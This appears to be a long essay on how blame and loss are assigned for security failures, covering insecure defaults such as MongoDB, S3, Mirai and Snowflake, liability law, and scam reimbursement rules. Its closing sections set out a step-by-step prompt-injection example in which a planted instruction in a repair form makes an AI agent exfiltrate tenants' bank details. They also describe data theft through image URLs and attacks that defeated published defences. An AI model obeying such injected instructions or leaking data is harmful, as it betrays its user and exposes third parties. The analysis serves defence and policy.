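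Comparing with the worst month overstates the fix's effect, but other starting points give similar results. Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) compared May 2011 with the rates for 2010 and found 59% fewer infections per scanned computer on XP and 74% fewer on Vista. Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* reported falls of 62% to 82%, depending on the Windows version, compared with January 2011, the month before the update. The download had already been available for well over a year, so the main change in February was that people no longer had to look for it.

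Attempted infections also fell on computers with Microsoft's security software, which Help Net Security's *Huge decline of Autorun-abusing malware* calls unexpected. The likely reason is that worms spread to new USB sticks from infected computers. Each computer the update protected was one fewer source of infection for everyone else, including people who hadn't installed it.

Microsoft's definition of a vulnerability would not have covered AutoRun, because the feature worked as its designers intended. *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report* (Faulhaber, Lambert and colleagues, 2011) estimated that abuse of AutoRun accounted for 43% of the infections that one Microsoft removal tool found in the first half of that year, against about 6% for attacks on software flaws. The estimate is rough because it divides each malware family's infections equally among the methods the family is known to use,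 and it includes some weeks before the update. But even a large error would leave AutoRun abuse well ahead of attacks on software flaws, so a team that looked only at vulnerabilities would have missed the larger source of infections.

Microsoft spokesman Jerry Bryant told The Register that disabling AutoRun for USB drives took so long because the industry first had to move to newer technology built into Windows. Makers of USB products had relied on AutoRun, and Microsoft needed their goodwill. No law required the change, although laws now require safer defaults for some other products. Microsoft left AutoRun working for CDs and DVDs, which criminals had shown little interest in using.

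### Did total harm fall, and what did users lose?

The AutoRun figures count infections on real computers, so they are better evidence of reduced harm than a count of emails. But they cover only malware that used AutoRun, and Threatpost's *AutoRun Infections Plummet Following Upgrade* reports Microsoft's warning that this malware had other ways to spread. The benefit also faded somewhat. Poremba's *Old Malware Problem Resurfaces* (2012) reported that AutoRun malware was returning by December 2012. Tom's Hardware's *Windows XP Has Twice the Infections of Windows 7* reported later Microsoft data in which the Autorun worm was still the most common malware family, at 11.3%, and infections of all kinds on XP were rising.

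Neither Proofpoint nor IBM counted how many people became victims before and after the block. Trend Micro's *Email Threat Landscape Report* credits the block with one decline in its 2022 figures, but the company's detections of new or unknown malware in email rose from 2.5 million to more than 3.7 million that year. Unknown malware could have increased for many reasons, so this doesn't show that the block failed, but nobody can fairly claim that harm fell by the same 66% as macro campaigns.

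The difference between the two cases probably comes from the attackers. A worm keeps using the methods its author built into it, so a closed route stays closed until someone writes a new worm. Criminals who send malware by email can change the attachment next week, though switching takes effort. Computer Weekly's *MS macro-blocking has forced cyber criminals to innovate* (2023) reports that no reliable replacement for macros had emerged a year later, and that groups were constantly testing new methods. Security teams had to keep up with each one.

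Blocking macros inconvenienced legitimate users more than restricting AutoRun did. After the AutoRun change, owners of some software sold on USB sticks had to open it by hand. Macro developers had to buy certificates or teach customers the "Unblock" steps, and offices had to sort out which of their servers Windows trusted. Most of that work had to be done only once, but it fell heavily on small firms without an IT department. Wolfe (2022), in *Timeline for VBA Macros Blocked by Default in Microsoft Office*, suspected that some people would tire of unblocking files one at a time and make their whole Downloads folder a Trusted Location. Office would then run every macro they downloaded without showing even the old yellow bar.

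Microsoft could have reduced both burdens by giving more notice and by solving the problem with company file servers before June instead of in July. These burdens justify careful preparation and might justify a delay of months. They do not explain well the six years between the administrator policy and the default, especially as Proofpoint still counted almost 700 VBA campaigns in 2021.

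## Find out who chose the unsafe setting: passwords, databases and cloud storage

Since 2022, Microsoft has blocked macros from the internet by default, so people who run one have had to get past the block. Giving up a safe setting takes some kind of decision, but people may keep an unsafe one without deciding anything. Before blaming a customer for an open database or a weak password, anyone judging the case should therefore find out whether the maker shipped the setting unsafe, the customer loosened a safe one, or the customer never knew there was anything to set.

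The remedy depends on who chose the unsafe setting. A new default helps most when the maker chose it. It helps less when customers have a reason to loosen the setting, although the maker can still make it harder to do so by accident. It is unfair to expect customers to correct a setting they don't know about, so the product has to ask them or choose a safe setting for them.

### Fail-safe defaults

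Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) listed eight principles for designing protection. One of them, fail-safe defaults, was credited to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Under this principle, a system refuses everyone until somebody grants access.

The argument rests on how people discover mistakes. If a hospital forgets to give a nurse access to a file, the nurse soon complains and somebody fixes it, but if it forgets to keep strangers out, the staff can still do their work and the mistake may go unnoticed for years. People will always overlook something in a large system, so it is safer if the system denies access to whatever they overlook.

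Saltzer and Schroeder offered their eight principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Another of the principles was that protection must be easy enough for people to use "routinely and automatically". Some people will switch off a default that refuses everything without explaining why.

### Mirai and the factory passwords

Mirai was malware that took over cameras, video recorders and routers in 2016 and used them to flood websites with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) describes how it spread. Each infected device tried random internet addresses until it found another device that accepted remote logins through Telnet, an old and unprotected method. It then tried ten username and password pairs, chosen at random from a list of 62, many of them factory settings.

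If a device's password was on the list, one visit had a 10 in 62 chance of success, or about 16%. After ten visits the chance was about 83%. Visits came often because thousands of infected devices were searching. Mirai took over nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak. In September 2016 it hit the security journalist Brian Krebs's site with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times the size of the average attack on that site. In October an attack on Dyn, which helps browsers find websites, disrupted Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter.

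The Chinese company XiongMai, which made parts for many of the cameras and recorders, told reporters that the biggest problem was users who hadn't changed the default password. Researchers at the security company Flashpoint found that owners of some XiongMai devices couldn't realistically do so. These devices had a separate Telnet password fixed in their built-in software, and the settings page neither showed it nor let anyone change it. An owner who set a strong password on that page would still have been vulnerable to Mirai.

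XiongMai recalled some products sold in the United States, but Antonakakis and colleagues found that the market shares and design decisions of a handful of manufacturers strongly influenced which devices Mirai infected. They recommended random default passwords as a first step, and network ports closed by default, so that a device would accept no outside connections until someone allowed them. Owners had little reason to notice a problem, because their cameras usually kept working while being used to attack others.

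### MongoDB, from open to closed

MongoDB is a database program that companies often run on their own servers. Early versions accepted connections from any computer that could reach the server and did not require a password. This was convenient for a developer trying out the program, but it let anyone in if the server was connected to the internet.

Users objected early. Shtylman, in *[SECURITY] mongodb 10gen debian package listens on all interfaces by default*, asked MongoDB to accept only local connections by default, meaning those from programs on the same machine, and warned that the standard Linux package left people's servers exposed "if they are not aware of this setting". According to Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid!*, Shtylman raised this in February 2012 and the company took a little over two years to change the setting. In July 2015, Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected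 devices, found nearly 30,000 open MongoDB databases holding 595 terabytes of data.

By December the number had risen to at least 35,000, and the most common version among them was released after the change. Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* inferred that many people were replacing the safe default with something less secure, and suggested that some had upgraded but kept an old configuration file.

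Another likely explanation puts less of the blame on customers. MongoDB had changed the default only in its most popular package formats for Linux. People who installed the program in other ways still got a version that accepted connections from anywhere. Some customers who seemed to have loosened a safe setting had probably kept the unsafe default.

In late December 2016, criminals began emptying open MongoDB databases and leaving notes that demanded bitcoin for the data. They hit more than 33,000 databases within weeks, according to SecurityWeek's *MongoDB Tightens Security Amid New Database Attacks*. Andreas Nilsson, MongoDB's director of product security, wrote that the attacks were preventable and told customers, "You need to use these features correctly" (ITPro's *26,000 unsecured MongoDB servers hit by ransomware* (2017)). He had been the engineer assigned to Shtylman's report. Outside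 specialists mostly agreed with the company, and one called running an open database "reckless".

When criminals attacked another 26,000 servers in September 2017, ITPro summarized the security community's advice as "change all default settings" after installation. But if every customer should change the same setting, the maker can change it once for all of them, which weakens the claim that only the customers were at fault.

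MongoDB's developers had already done so. MongoDB's *Bind to localhost by default* (2017) records that by May they had built the restriction into the program, and version 3.6 brought it to all customers in December. A customer who wants outside connections now has to turn them on. Until then, programs on other computers may get the error "Connection refused", and the developers planned a startup message explaining why. Forgetting to turn on outside connections now shows up at once, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended for such mistakes.

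The company's technology chief also restated the limit of its responsibility, saying "we can't help you at that point" if customers turned on networking without authentication (Ottenheimer, in *New MongoDB 3.6 Security Features*). That was much fairer in 2017 than it would have been in 2012, because customers now had to turn on networking themselves. But the new default still didn't require a password, so that one change was enough to open the whole database.

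*MongoDB Ransom Isn’t Back* (Morag, 2026), a study by the security company Flare, found about 3,100 MongoDB servers open to anyone, roughly a tenth of Shodan's 2015 figure. The safer default probably explains part of the drop, but attacks also removed some databases and frightened other owners into closing theirs, and the two counts may define "open" differently. Criminals had wiped 1,416 of the 3,100. *The Hidden Ransomware Economy Running on Exposed Databases* (Paganini, 2026) reports a five-year study that found ransom notes on 3,525 of 3,532 exposed MongoDB systems. The studies probably selected their servers differently, so the gap between 46% and nearly 100% is weak evidence of a trend, but either rate makes leaving a database open very risky.

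Part of what remains is hard to blame on either MongoDB or its customers. Morag found 763 packages on Docker Hub, a site for sharing ready-to-run software, that configured MongoDB to accept connections from anywhere. Two of the projects had more than 15,000 downloads each. Such a package exposes the database only if someone also connects it to the outside network, which people commonly do. That person may think MongoDB's safe default still applies, even though the package's author removed it.

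### Public storage on Amazon S3

Amazon S3 is a cloud service that stores files in containers called buckets. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has always made new buckets private, so a public bucket meant that somebody had changed the setting.

In 2013 the security company Rapid7 looked at 12,328 Amazon S3 storage buckets and found that 1,951 were public. These held 126 billion files. Most were images, but others contained sales records, employees' personal details and source code with passwords in it. ITPro's *AWS S3 problems* gave the common verdict: "Amazon is not at fault here, users are, plain and simple". Rapid7 also attributed the problem to the buckets' owners.

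The verdict was right about who had changed the setting, but it did little to explain why so many people had, beyond the suggestion that they liked to fiddle with options they didn't understand. One reason was that the options were confusing. An owner could grant access to "Authenticated Users", which sounds like a company's own staff, but the group included anyone in the world with an AWS account. An owner who chose it might not have known that the files were public.

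Blaming owners also didn't stop the leaks. Rapid7 reported in December 2018 that search tools were finding more than 49,000 public buckets. The education company McGraw-Hill exposed personal information on more than 100,000 students, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *The Data on the Danger of Publicly Exposed S3 Buckets*. The digital marketing company Reindeer went out of business and left 50,000 customer files in a public bucket, with no owner to correct the mistake.

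AWS introduced Block Public Access in 2018. It overrides other permissions, so a bucket stays private even if someone later writes a rule that would open it. At first it was on by default only for buckets created through the AWS website. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) announced that from April 2023 the default would cover every new bucket, including the many that companies create with scripts. Existing buckets did not change.

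AWS's *Heads-Up* explains that customers can still publish files by creating the bucket, deleting the block on public access, which requires a particular permission, and then granting public access. If they don't delete the block first, AWS rejects the new rule with an "Access Denied" error. This will probably stop people who loosen a bucket by mistake, and it adds one step for those running a public website.

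The results so far are modest. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found that 1.48% of the S3 buckets it sampled in 2024 were effectively public, down from 1.5% a year earlier (*State of Cloud Security*, 2024). The share covered by a public access block rose from 73% to 79%, but *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reported that adoption was levelling off. This is roughly what one would expect, since the default doesn't change old buckets and owners of public websites have good reason to remove it. On Microsoft's Azure, the public share fell from 5% to 2.6% over the same year, and Microsoft had begun to block public access on new accounts in November 2023. Datadog concludes that secure defaults are "extremely powerful", which the Azure figures support better than the S3 ones.

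### Snowflake's optional second factor

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. In 2024, criminals logged in to its customers' accounts with passwords that malware had stolen from the computers of employees and contractors. Snowflake and Mandiant, the security company that investigated, told roughly 165 organisations that they might be affected. The criminals stole call and text records covering nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers. They also offered for sale what they said were the details of 560 million Ticketmaster customers.

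Snowflake first said it had found no evidence of a vulnerability, misconfiguration or breach of its own platform. Mandiant's findings supported this. The affected accounts had no second login factor. Some of the passwords had been stolen years before, the earliest by malware dating from November 2020, and nobody had changed them. The customers also hadn't restricted which networks could connect.

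Customers had therefore neglected several ordinary precautions, and this is the strongest case of the four for blaming them. They were companies with IT departments, and most knew what a second factor was. But Snowflake left it off unless individual users enrolled themselves, and administrators had no simple way to require it for everyone. Snowflake added that option in July 2024, after the thefts, and made the requirement the default for people using accounts created from October.

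In December 2024 Snowflake announced that it would end password-only logins by November 2025, and it later moved the last stages into 2026. It had reason to go slowly because many database "users" are other programs, which can't answer a prompt on a phone. Customers had to find those programs and give them another way to log in.

Even if Snowflake was right that its platform had no flaw, it could still have had the best opportunity to prevent the thefts. Each of the 165 customers could protect only its own account, and had to think of doing so. Snowflake could see which of its customers' accounts relied on a password alone.

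### What the shared responsibility model settles

Cloud companies usually answer questions of blame with the shared responsibility model. In AWS's version, AWS is responsible for security *of* the cloud, meaning the buildings, machines and software that run its services. The customer is responsible for security *in* the cloud, which includes its data and who can see it. The customer's duties depend on the service. A customer who rents a virtual computer has to update its operating system, while a customer of S3 doesn't, but still decides who can open the files.

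This division is useful because customers know not to assume that AWS checks their permissions, and AWS's staff know not to alter them. It would also be unreasonable to expect a storage company to know which of a customer's files are secret.

The model defines who operates a control, but not who chose its default setting, how easy the control was to find or whether its label was clear. A company shifts blame when it uses the customer's responsibility for operating a control to dismiss those other questions. It then applies "the customer is responsible for configuration" even to settings that the customer has never touched.

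Kubernetes is a system for running many programs across a group of servers. Datadog found that almost half of the groups running on AWS's managed version had a control interface open to the internet, and that more than a quarter kept no record of what people did with it. Datadog attributes the missing records to the default, which leaves record-keeping off. Under the shared responsibility model, the contract makes the customer responsible for turning it on, but AWS chose the default.

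People rarely change the defaults that vendors choose. Azure's AI service automatically creates long-lived access keys with each new resource, and 97% of organisations leave that setting unchanged, according to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026). Only 17% of organisations using Amazon's equivalent, Bedrock, use that service's own long-lived keys. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers organisations that have such keys available and the second covers those that use them. But it would be odd to assume that the 97% considered the risk and accepted it.

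In April 2023 AWS changed the default for bucket permissions, although customers were responsible for those permissions before the change and still are. This is good evidence that the shared responsibility model doesn't settle whether an unsafe default is a design fault.

### When an insecure default counts as a flaw

CWE-1188, the Common Weakness Enumeration's category for insecure defaults, treats them as a weakness in the product even if the maker expected someone else to change them, and the CVE rules recommend treating them as vulnerabilities. MongoDB's early versions fit CWE-1188 well, as do devices with a shared factory password that the owner can change. If the owner can't change it, as with some XiongMai devices, the flaw fits more naturally in the separate category for hard-coded passwords. S3 doesn't fit CWE-1188, because its default was private. Snowflake's case is arguable, because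 a finder could call password-only login an insecure default, while Snowflake could reply that a password is a real protection and that criminals had to steal it first.

A 2023 case shows how far attitudes had moved since XiongMai blamed its users. Attackers broke into industrial controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics, including one at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The factory password was "1111". The US cybersecurity agency CISA told water companies to change it, but the default password also received a CVE number, and CISA listed it among the vulnerabilities known to be exploited. Unitronics then updated its software to make customers replace the password.

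### Laws and pledges on defaults

CISA had started its Secure by Design programme in April 2023 to persuade makers to take this burden off their customers. In May 2024, 68 companies signed its pledge, and by early 2025 more than 250 had. They promised to show measurable progress within a year on seven goals, including reducing default passwords and increasing the use of a second login factor.

The pledge is voluntary and has no penalties, so it depends on CISA continuing to ask for results. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, two senior officials who had led the programme, left in April 2025, while the agency was losing staff. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a related government-wide rule that required suppliers to attest that they developed their software securely. Each federal agency now decides what to ask of its suppliers. The federal government can still influence software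 makers through what it buys, but they have less reason than in 2024 to see the pledge as a sign of coming regulation.

Elsewhere, legislators have turned some of the same ideas into duties.

| Law | What it covers | Duty on defaults | In force | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 327 | Devices that connect to the internet | Reasonable security. For remote logins, a unique factory password or a forced change at first use is enough | 1 January 2020 | State and local government lawyers |
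| UK product security regime | Consumer devices such as cameras, routers and smart televisions | Each password must be unique to the device or chosen by the user | 29 April 2024 | A national regulator, with fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most hardware and software products that connect to a device or network | A secure default configuration, with a way to reset the product to it | 11 December 2027 for this duty | National authorities, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |

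The California and UK laws directly address the weakness Mirai exploited, because a list of 62 logins is little use against devices that each have a different password. The UK law also bars makers from numbering the passwords in sequence. Neither law does much to regulate a product's other settings, though California's general requirement of reasonable security might cover some of them.

The European law is broader because its duty covers the whole configuration. A maker can agree otherwise only with a business customer, and only for a product made to that customer's order. Standard terms that make the buyer responsible for securing the product would not be enough. If the duty had applied in 2012, MongoDB would have found it very hard to defend a database that let anyone connect without a password.

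The Cyber Resilience Act also affects classification, because it defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. Unlike Microsoft's definition, it doesn't require the weakness to be accidental. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Arguably, they already have to report an unsafe default that criminals are exploiting, more than a year before they have to ship safe defaults.

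None of the three laws would have done much for S3 or Snowflake customers. The California and UK laws cover devices. The Cyber Resilience Act covers online processing that a product needs to work, but a cloud service sold on its own mostly falls under another EU law, the NIS2 directive. NIS2 requires cloud providers to manage their security risks, but it has no similarly worded requirement that a customer's account start out safe. AWS and Snowflake changed their defaults though no such law required it, and customers of a slower provider would have to rely on their contract with it.

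## Decide who bears the loss

A bank customer in the United States who writes her PIN on her debit card and then loses the card has been careless. But if she tells the bank within two business days of noticing, federal rules limit her loss to $50 and the bank must cover the rest. The bank can't raise that limit, even though she wrote her PIN on the card.

The law often shifts a loss to another party for reasons other than blame. That party may be better able to prevent future losses or to spread this one over many customers. So a judge can make a company pay without finding that it behaved badly, even if the judge finds that the user was careless.

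### The cheapest cost avoider

The best-known argument for this comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who wanted the law to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. He argued that the law should therefore put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. That party will then compare the cost of prevention with the cost of compensating victims and choose the lower.

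The older approach, the Learned Hand test, is named after an American judge and treats people as negligent if they skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Herley's rule for judging security advice has the same form. A court that applies the Hand test has to make this comparison itself. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed that the court ask only who was in the best position to make the comparison and act on it.

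Here is an example with invented numbers. A program has a million users, whose time is worth £10 an hour. Each year scammers exploit one of its features to take £2,000 each from 2,000 users, £4 million in all. If every user spent a minute a day on caution, half the losses would stop. The maker could instead redesign the feature for £1 million a year, which would stop 80% of the losses but cause users £100,000 worth of inconvenience.

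| Choice | Yearly cost of prevention | Losses that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does anything | £0 | £4 million | £4 million |
| Every user spends a minute a day | £60.8 million | £2 million | £62.8 million |
| The maker changes the design | £1.1 million | £0.8 million | £1.9 million |

If users bear the losses, probably nobody will act. Spending a minute a day on precautions costs each user about £61 a year and saves £2 on average, and the maker gains nothing by spending £1 million on a safer design. If the maker has to repay victims, it will change the design, because that costs £1 million and saves it £3.2 million in repayments. It can recover its costs by charging each of its million users £1.80 more, and no user is left with a £2,000 loss.

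The answer would change if only 5,000 administrators could turn the feature on and a ten-minute check by each would prevent nearly all the losses. The checks would cost about £8,300 in total, so the administrators would be the cheapest cost avoiders.

Real cases rarely come with such figures. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises the economist Mario Rizzo's objection that the cheaper cost avoider is too hard for courts to identify while technology keeps changing. Phishing partly supports this objection, because passkeys have made banks much better able to prevent it than they were in 2009. But a court often needs only a rough comparison. In the first version of the example, the maker would still be the cheapest cost avoider even if the redesign cost 30 times as much.

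### Do people grow careless when somebody else pays?

If a bank repays every victim, customers have less reason to check whom they are paying. Economists call this moral hazard, and it is the main objection to shifting losses away from users. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in an encyclopedia entry on the economics of liability, distinguish accidents that only one side can prevent from accidents in which both sides' care matters. Most fraud is of the second kind, so lawmakers usually put most of the loss on the company but leave the customer some reason to be careful.

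The United Kingdom has tried this on a large scale with authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which criminals deceive people into sending them money. Some banks had repaid victims under a voluntary code, and since 7 October 2024 payment firms have been required to repay them.

- The victim can recover up to £85,000 per claim, and the firm may deduct up to £100.
- The sending firm repays the victim and can reclaim half from the firm that received the money. The receiving firm therefore has a reason to look for criminals among its own customers.
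- The firm can refuse if it proves gross negligence, for example that the customer recklessly ignored a specific warning about that payment. Ordinary carelessness is not enough.
- Neither the deduction nor the gross-negligence exception applies to customers whose vulnerability left them less able to protect themselves from the scam.

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that in the first 18 months victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible scams. Firms rejected 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care. The regulator sees no sign that people have become significantly less cautious, but the rejection rate is weak evidence for this, because firms would still have to repay customers who became much more careless without being grossly negligent.

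An evaluation commissioned by the regulator is more useful because it looked at fraud itself. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* puts the fall in losses over Faster Payments, the main UK system for instant transfers, at around 21%, or £73 million a year. According to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026), there were also about 35,000 fewer scams, and the firms with the worst records improved most. We would expect that pattern if firms were trying to avoid costs, since those with the most fraud had the most to gain from preventing it.

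Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) covers only the first year and draws no conclusions about long-running scams, many of which victims had not yet reported. According to the evaluation, the reimbursement rule was also not the only reason firms tightened their controls, which they had begun to do in 2023. Some customers may have grown careless while the new controls more than made up for it. That would still be a good result for a scheme meant to reduce losses, but it wouldn't disprove moral hazard.

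The scheme also leaves out companies that might prevent scams cheaply. Many scams begin with an advertisement, social media message or phone call, but the platforms and phone companies that carry them pay nothing under these rules. In *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, the Payment Systems Regulator asks technology and phone companies to do their part and promises to publish data on which platforms the criminals use.

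### Who pressed "send"?

The American rules depend on who made the payment. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its implementing regulation protect consumers from transfers that somebody else made without authority. A customer who reports a lost card promptly can lose up to $50. One who waits longer can lose up to $500, or more if they don't report a fraudulent transfer within 60 days of receiving the bank statement that shows it. The customer's negligence doesn't raise these limits.

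Suppose a caller pretends to be from the bank. If he talks the customer into reading out a security code and uses it to empty her account, the transfer is unauthorised and the bank must generally repay her. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, confirmed this in 2021. If he persuades her to send him the money herself, banks generally treat the payment as authorised, and she has no federal right to get it back, even if the lie and the loss are the same.

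Banks argue that they did what the customer told them, and that making them bear the loss would invite false claims. Consumer advocates answer that the banks built the instant payment networks and can see when dozens of strangers send money to a new account. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued the operator of Zelle, an instant payment service, and three large banks in December 2024 over fraud on the service. It dropped the case in March 2025, and New York's attorney general sued the operator that August.

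Knowing who pressed "send" is a poor way to tell who could have prevented the loss. But a bank can check who pressed it in minutes, whereas the British rule requires a judgment about the customer's state of mind. That judgment seems manageable, since British firms closed 82% of claims within five business days.

### Misuse, warnings and safer designs

Payment rules cover money that leaves a bank account. For other harm, victims may turn to product liability law, which can require a maker to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the maker took reasonable care.

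Courts generally don't excuse a maker because the user made a foreseeable mistake. The usual example is a factory press without a guard. The worker knows the press is dangerous and should keep his hands out, but over thousands of repetitions somebody's attention will slip. American courts commonly ask whether a reasonable alternative design, such as a guard, would have reduced the danger. The leading American summary of the law adds that a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design.

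The European Union has now written similar ideas into its rules for software. Under its Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, its instructions, the needs of its intended users, and the effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. Under the preamble, in *Liability for defective products* (2024), foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes that result "from a lack of concentration". Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

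This is much harder on makers than the CVE rules, under which good documentation can help excuse a default. But a later improvement doesn't by itself prove that the older product was defective, so a victim of an Office macro could not win just by showing that Microsoft blocked macros in 2022.

Under the directive, if a defect and an outsider's act, such as a hack, together cause the damage, the maker still owes the full amount. If the victim was also at fault, a court may reduce the payment or refuse it. For example, a victim who lost €1,000 and was held 30% responsible would receive €700, though the directive sets no percentages. The maker can't use its terms of service to exclude or limit what it owes the victim.

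Its main weakness for security cases is that it covers only death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. Leaked data and purely financial losses don't count by themselves, so it wouldn't cover most of the losses in the precedents so far, such as stolen passwords and emptied accounts. Only individuals can claim, so a company whose customer records leak must rely on its contract or on other law.

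### When the European rules start

The directive applies to products first marketed after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date in May from 9 December. The old directive covers products marketed before 9 December, so under the original wording neither directive would have covered products marketed on that day.

Each of the 27 member states has to pass its own law by 9 December, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany has since finished too, and its parliament passed the law on 8 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament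 on 4 December. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't enforce the directive directly against a company, though courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

National laws will also differ a little. Covington (2025) notes that most of the countries with published laws or drafts let makers escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, while Finland's draft does not. This defence is unlikely to help the maker of an AI agent in a prompt injection case, because the weakness is publicly known, and the defence doesn't cover a known defect just because it is hard to fix.

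### When an AI agent acts with the user's permission

If a human assistant exceeds her instructions, her employer may have to honour the deal she made, but can then try to recover the loss from her. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't owe anybody money. American law treats software as a tool of whoever uses it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, a program can make a binding contract for its user even if no human reviewed the terms.

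These rules mostly settle whether the user has to honour a purchase from a shop. Whether the user can then recover the money from the agent's maker depends on the contract between them and on the law of negligence and product liability.

Since January 2026, a California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to both makers and users, so it doesn't settle which of them bears the loss, and either can still argue that somebody else was at fault.

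Lawmakers wrote the payment rules for people, and how they apply to agents is unsettled. Suppose hidden text in an email makes an agent send $900 from its user's account to a criminal. The user and the bank could each make a reasonable case. The user could say that the criminal made the transfer without authority, so the American limit of $50 or $500 on her loss should apply. The bank could cite the official commentary, under which a customer who lends a card to a relative or co-worker bears the loss if that person spends more than she allowed, until she tells the bank to stop. In Britain, an APP scam requires the criminal to deceive the customer, but here only the agent was deceived.

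The Product Liability Directive gives clearer answers for the harms it covers. Its preamble treats AI providers as manufacturers, including those that supply their systems online, and makes them liable for harm if they design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Suppose an injected instruction makes an agent delete the only copies of a family's photographs and email the family's bank statements to a stranger. If the agent was defective, the family could claim for the photographs but not for the leak, although data protection law might help with the leak. If the family had clicked "Always allow", they wouldn't automatically lose the claim, but a court could treat the click as fault and reduce their compensation.

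The agent's maker is liable for a defective connector if it supplied the connector or consented to its integration. Merely making the connection possible or recommending certain brands doesn't count as consent. The connector's author may also be exempt, because the directive excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a business. If neither is liable for the connector, the family would have to show that the agent itself was defective, perhaps because its maker should have foreseen what such connectors could do in combination.

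The European Commission proposed separate rules on liability for AI in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament wanted the rules back, while the centre-right argued that Europe already had enough regulation.

The most prominent American lawsuit over AI agents is unlikely to settle how much a user's consent should count. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an attack in which the company's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a security test. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. No customer had set the agents' permissions, so OpenAI cannot argue that a user consented to them.

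## Establish what an agent's user agreed to: permissions and their combinations

People usually approve an AI agent's connectors one at a time, sometimes weeks apart, and each request can be reasonable on its own. When something goes wrong, the agent's maker can truthfully say that the user granted every permission, as Anthropic did in the calendar case. But the user may never have considered what the permissions could do together. Anyone judging the case has to find out what the combination made possible and whether the user had any way to see that.

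### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named the best-known dangerous combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Willison warns that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into handing over its user's data.

Suppose a landlord connects an agent to a folder of tenancy records, a public web form for reporting repairs, and a service that can text any phone number. An attack could go like this.

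1. A stranger fills in the repair form. Below a complaint about a dripping tap, the stranger writes that the assistant should look up the tenants' bank details and text them to a certain number.
2. The next morning the landlord asks the agent to summarise the new repairs.
3. The agent reads the form, and the model may act on the stranger's sentence as well as the landlord's request.
4. The agent opens the tenancy records, which the landlord has allowed it to read.
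5. It texts the bank details to the stranger, using the service the landlord has allowed it to use.
6. The landlord gets a summary of repairs, which may not mention the texts.

The agent stayed within its permissions. Removing any one of them would have stopped the theft, because the stranger needed a way to reach the agent, something worth stealing and a way to get it out. Models don't respond the same way every time, so this one might have ignored the stranger, but the stranger could have filled in the form again with different wording.

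The ability to send data out is the easiest part to overlook. Willison points out that almost any web request can carry stolen data, even one that loads a picture. The hidden instruction can tell the agent to load a picture from the attacker's site and add the stolen text to the end of the picture's address, which the attacker's server then records in full. A connector that the user thinks of as a way to read web pages may therefore also be able to send data out.

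By June 2025 researchers had shown this kind of theft in more than a dozen products, including versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which the data left. They could do this because they controlled the whole product. Willison concludes that once users mix tools from different sources, "there's nothing those vendors can do to protect you", so users must avoid the combination themselves.

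This is right about a company that makes one connector, since it can't know what else the user has installed. But it is too strong for the company that makes the agent, because its program has the full list of connectors and passes on every request to them. For example, once the agent has read the public form, the program could ask the landlord before sending any text, though the landlord might find this a nuisance.

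Filters that try to recognise hidden instructions are less promising. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. If such a filter stopped 95% of attempts, and each attempt were independent, a stranger who submitted 50 differently worded forms would have a 92% chance of getting at least one through.

Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, also describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by 14 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences, adjusting their methods until something worked, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

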